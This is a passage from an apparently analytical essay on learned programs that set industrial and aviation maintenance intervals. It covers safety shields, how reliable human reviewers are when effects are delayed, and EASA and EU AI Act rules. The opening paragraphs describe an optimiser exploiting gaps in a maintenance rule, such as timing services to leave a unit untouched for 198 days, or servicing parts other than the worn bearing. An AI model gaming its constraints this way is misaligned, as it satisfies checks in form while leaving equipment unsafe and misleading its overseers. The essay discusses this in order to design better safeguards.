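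Rokhforoz and Fink take the amount of maintenance that the filter enforces from safety regulation, and they assume that whoever set it had a sound model of the equipment. A rule can also leave gaps. If it requires one day of maintenance in each fixed block of 100 days, a program can maintain a unit on the first day of one block and the last day of the next, leaving it untouched for 198 days. The mask in the bearing study had a different gap, since it required the crew to service something, but that didn't have to be the worn bearing.

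A shield can use a model to look ahead and block actions that would lead to failure, but it must look further ahead than the time between the last chance to prevent a failure and the failure itself. Looking 20 steps ahead was enough to protect bearings that the crew could restore at any time. The same shield would let the policy skip every corrosion treatment, because nothing bad happens for 515 steps, and by the time it predicted a failure, it would be too late to prevent it. Late measurements can also lead a shield to approve an action based on a state that has already passed. Alves Neto lists certifying stability as an open problem for learned controllers with such delays.

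The simplest shield is a fixed maximum interval. In the simulator example, with a maximum of 1,000 hours, the program would choose 1,000, at a true cost of 39, close to the minimum of 38. The plant would gain most of the available benefit while going only moderately beyond its experience. But the engineers would have to set the maximum without knowing the true wear curve, so they would need to raise it in stages and measure wear directly at each one.

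### Can reviewers catch a bad recommendation?

A plant might let the program make recommendations and have an engineer decide whether to follow them. There is little direct evidence on how well engineers judge recommendations whose effects are years away, and Flight 261 is discouraging. The airline and the regulator had both accepted longer intervals for lubrication and for the check that could have revealed the wear. One person interviewed by The Seattle Times said the interval was whatever the inspector and the airline agreed made sense, and called it "a very gray area". A single accident can't show how often reviewers make such mistakes, because good decisions to extend an interval don't lead to investigations.

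Controlled experiments have mostly used quicker decisions. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran and colleagues (2024) observed 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. The doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones. But they didn't look more closely at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, so there was little sign that the explanations helped them recognize it.

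A dangerous drug dose is easier to recognise than a dangerous maintenance interval, because a doctor knows roughly what the drug will do within hours. An engineer who approves an interval of 2,500 hours instead of 700 may see no result for years, and without feedback can't learn which doubts are worth acting on. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, and a reviewer rejects 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones, the reviewer will reject about 55 safe recommendations for every dangerous one. Managers would soon see many apparently pointless rejections, and would have some reason to ask the reviewer to be less cautious.

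EASA (2026) makes a similar point in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It warns that people may trust a system's output too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. Authorities should ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. To have a realistic role in reviewing a longer service interval, an engineer would need time and data for a separate reliability analysis, because only reading the program's explanation and pressing "approve" adds very little protection.

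Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, discuss the same difficulty for public agencies, using the inspection and repair of city infrastructure as their example. Some people want an algorithm assessed before an agency adopts it, when its costs and benefits aren't known yet, while others want it assessed afterwards, when avoidable harm may already have happened. Henderson and colleagues suggest that algorithms which learn in stages could reduce this problem, because they make some decisions at random and the agency can measure the effects as it goes.

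If a plant randomly assigns machines to the longer interval, it knows the probabilities that importance weighting needs, and unrecorded signs of trouble, such as a rattle, can't influence the choice. Random assignment doesn't shorten the wait for evidence unless the plant also measures wear on the chosen machines.

### What regulators require

Existing aviation rules would apply to a program that recommends longer maintenance intervals. Flight 261's longer intervals needed FAA approval, and the ATR order sets a maximum that operators must follow whatever their software recommends. EASA is now developing further rules specifically for artificial intelligence.

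On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA invited comments from both manned and unmanned aviation.

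The proposal isn't yet law. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that the public comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA covers reinforcement learning in separate technical guidance, its concept paper on artificial intelligence. The proposed third issue, released in June 2026 with comments due by 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The concept paper is not binding, but it may shape later rules.

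EASA's conference paper gives the clearest indication of how the agency might treat a maintenance program. A tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if people fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation bases safety-related work on output that nobody has checked in this way, EASA wants the tool qualified, and to a stricter standard where the risk is greater. This distinction is sensible but harder to apply when consequences are delayed. An engineer can verify a detected crack by looking at the part, but verifying a 2,500-hour interval means predicting the part's condition by then, possibly from the same incomplete records that the program used.

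The paper also suggests questions that authorities could ask, such as whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, what the system should not be used for, and how the operator will detect declining performance after deployment. The last question matters most for slow damage. An operator that monitors only failures could answer it satisfactorily for years while wear accumulates, so a regulator would need to ask for measurements of wear.

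EASA's examples suggest that it has so far had simpler maintenance tools in mind. Waller's slides from November 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list support for visual inspection and troubleshooting. Mechanics can usually check the output of either on the spot. The agency's 2026 paper mentions predictive maintenance as a use the industry is exploring.

Outside aviation, the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems will now apply later than planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including some in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. A system already in service before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A program that schedules bearing services in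 an ordinary factory may be neither a listed use nor a safety component, in which case the factory's owner would have to set the standard of evidence without these rules.
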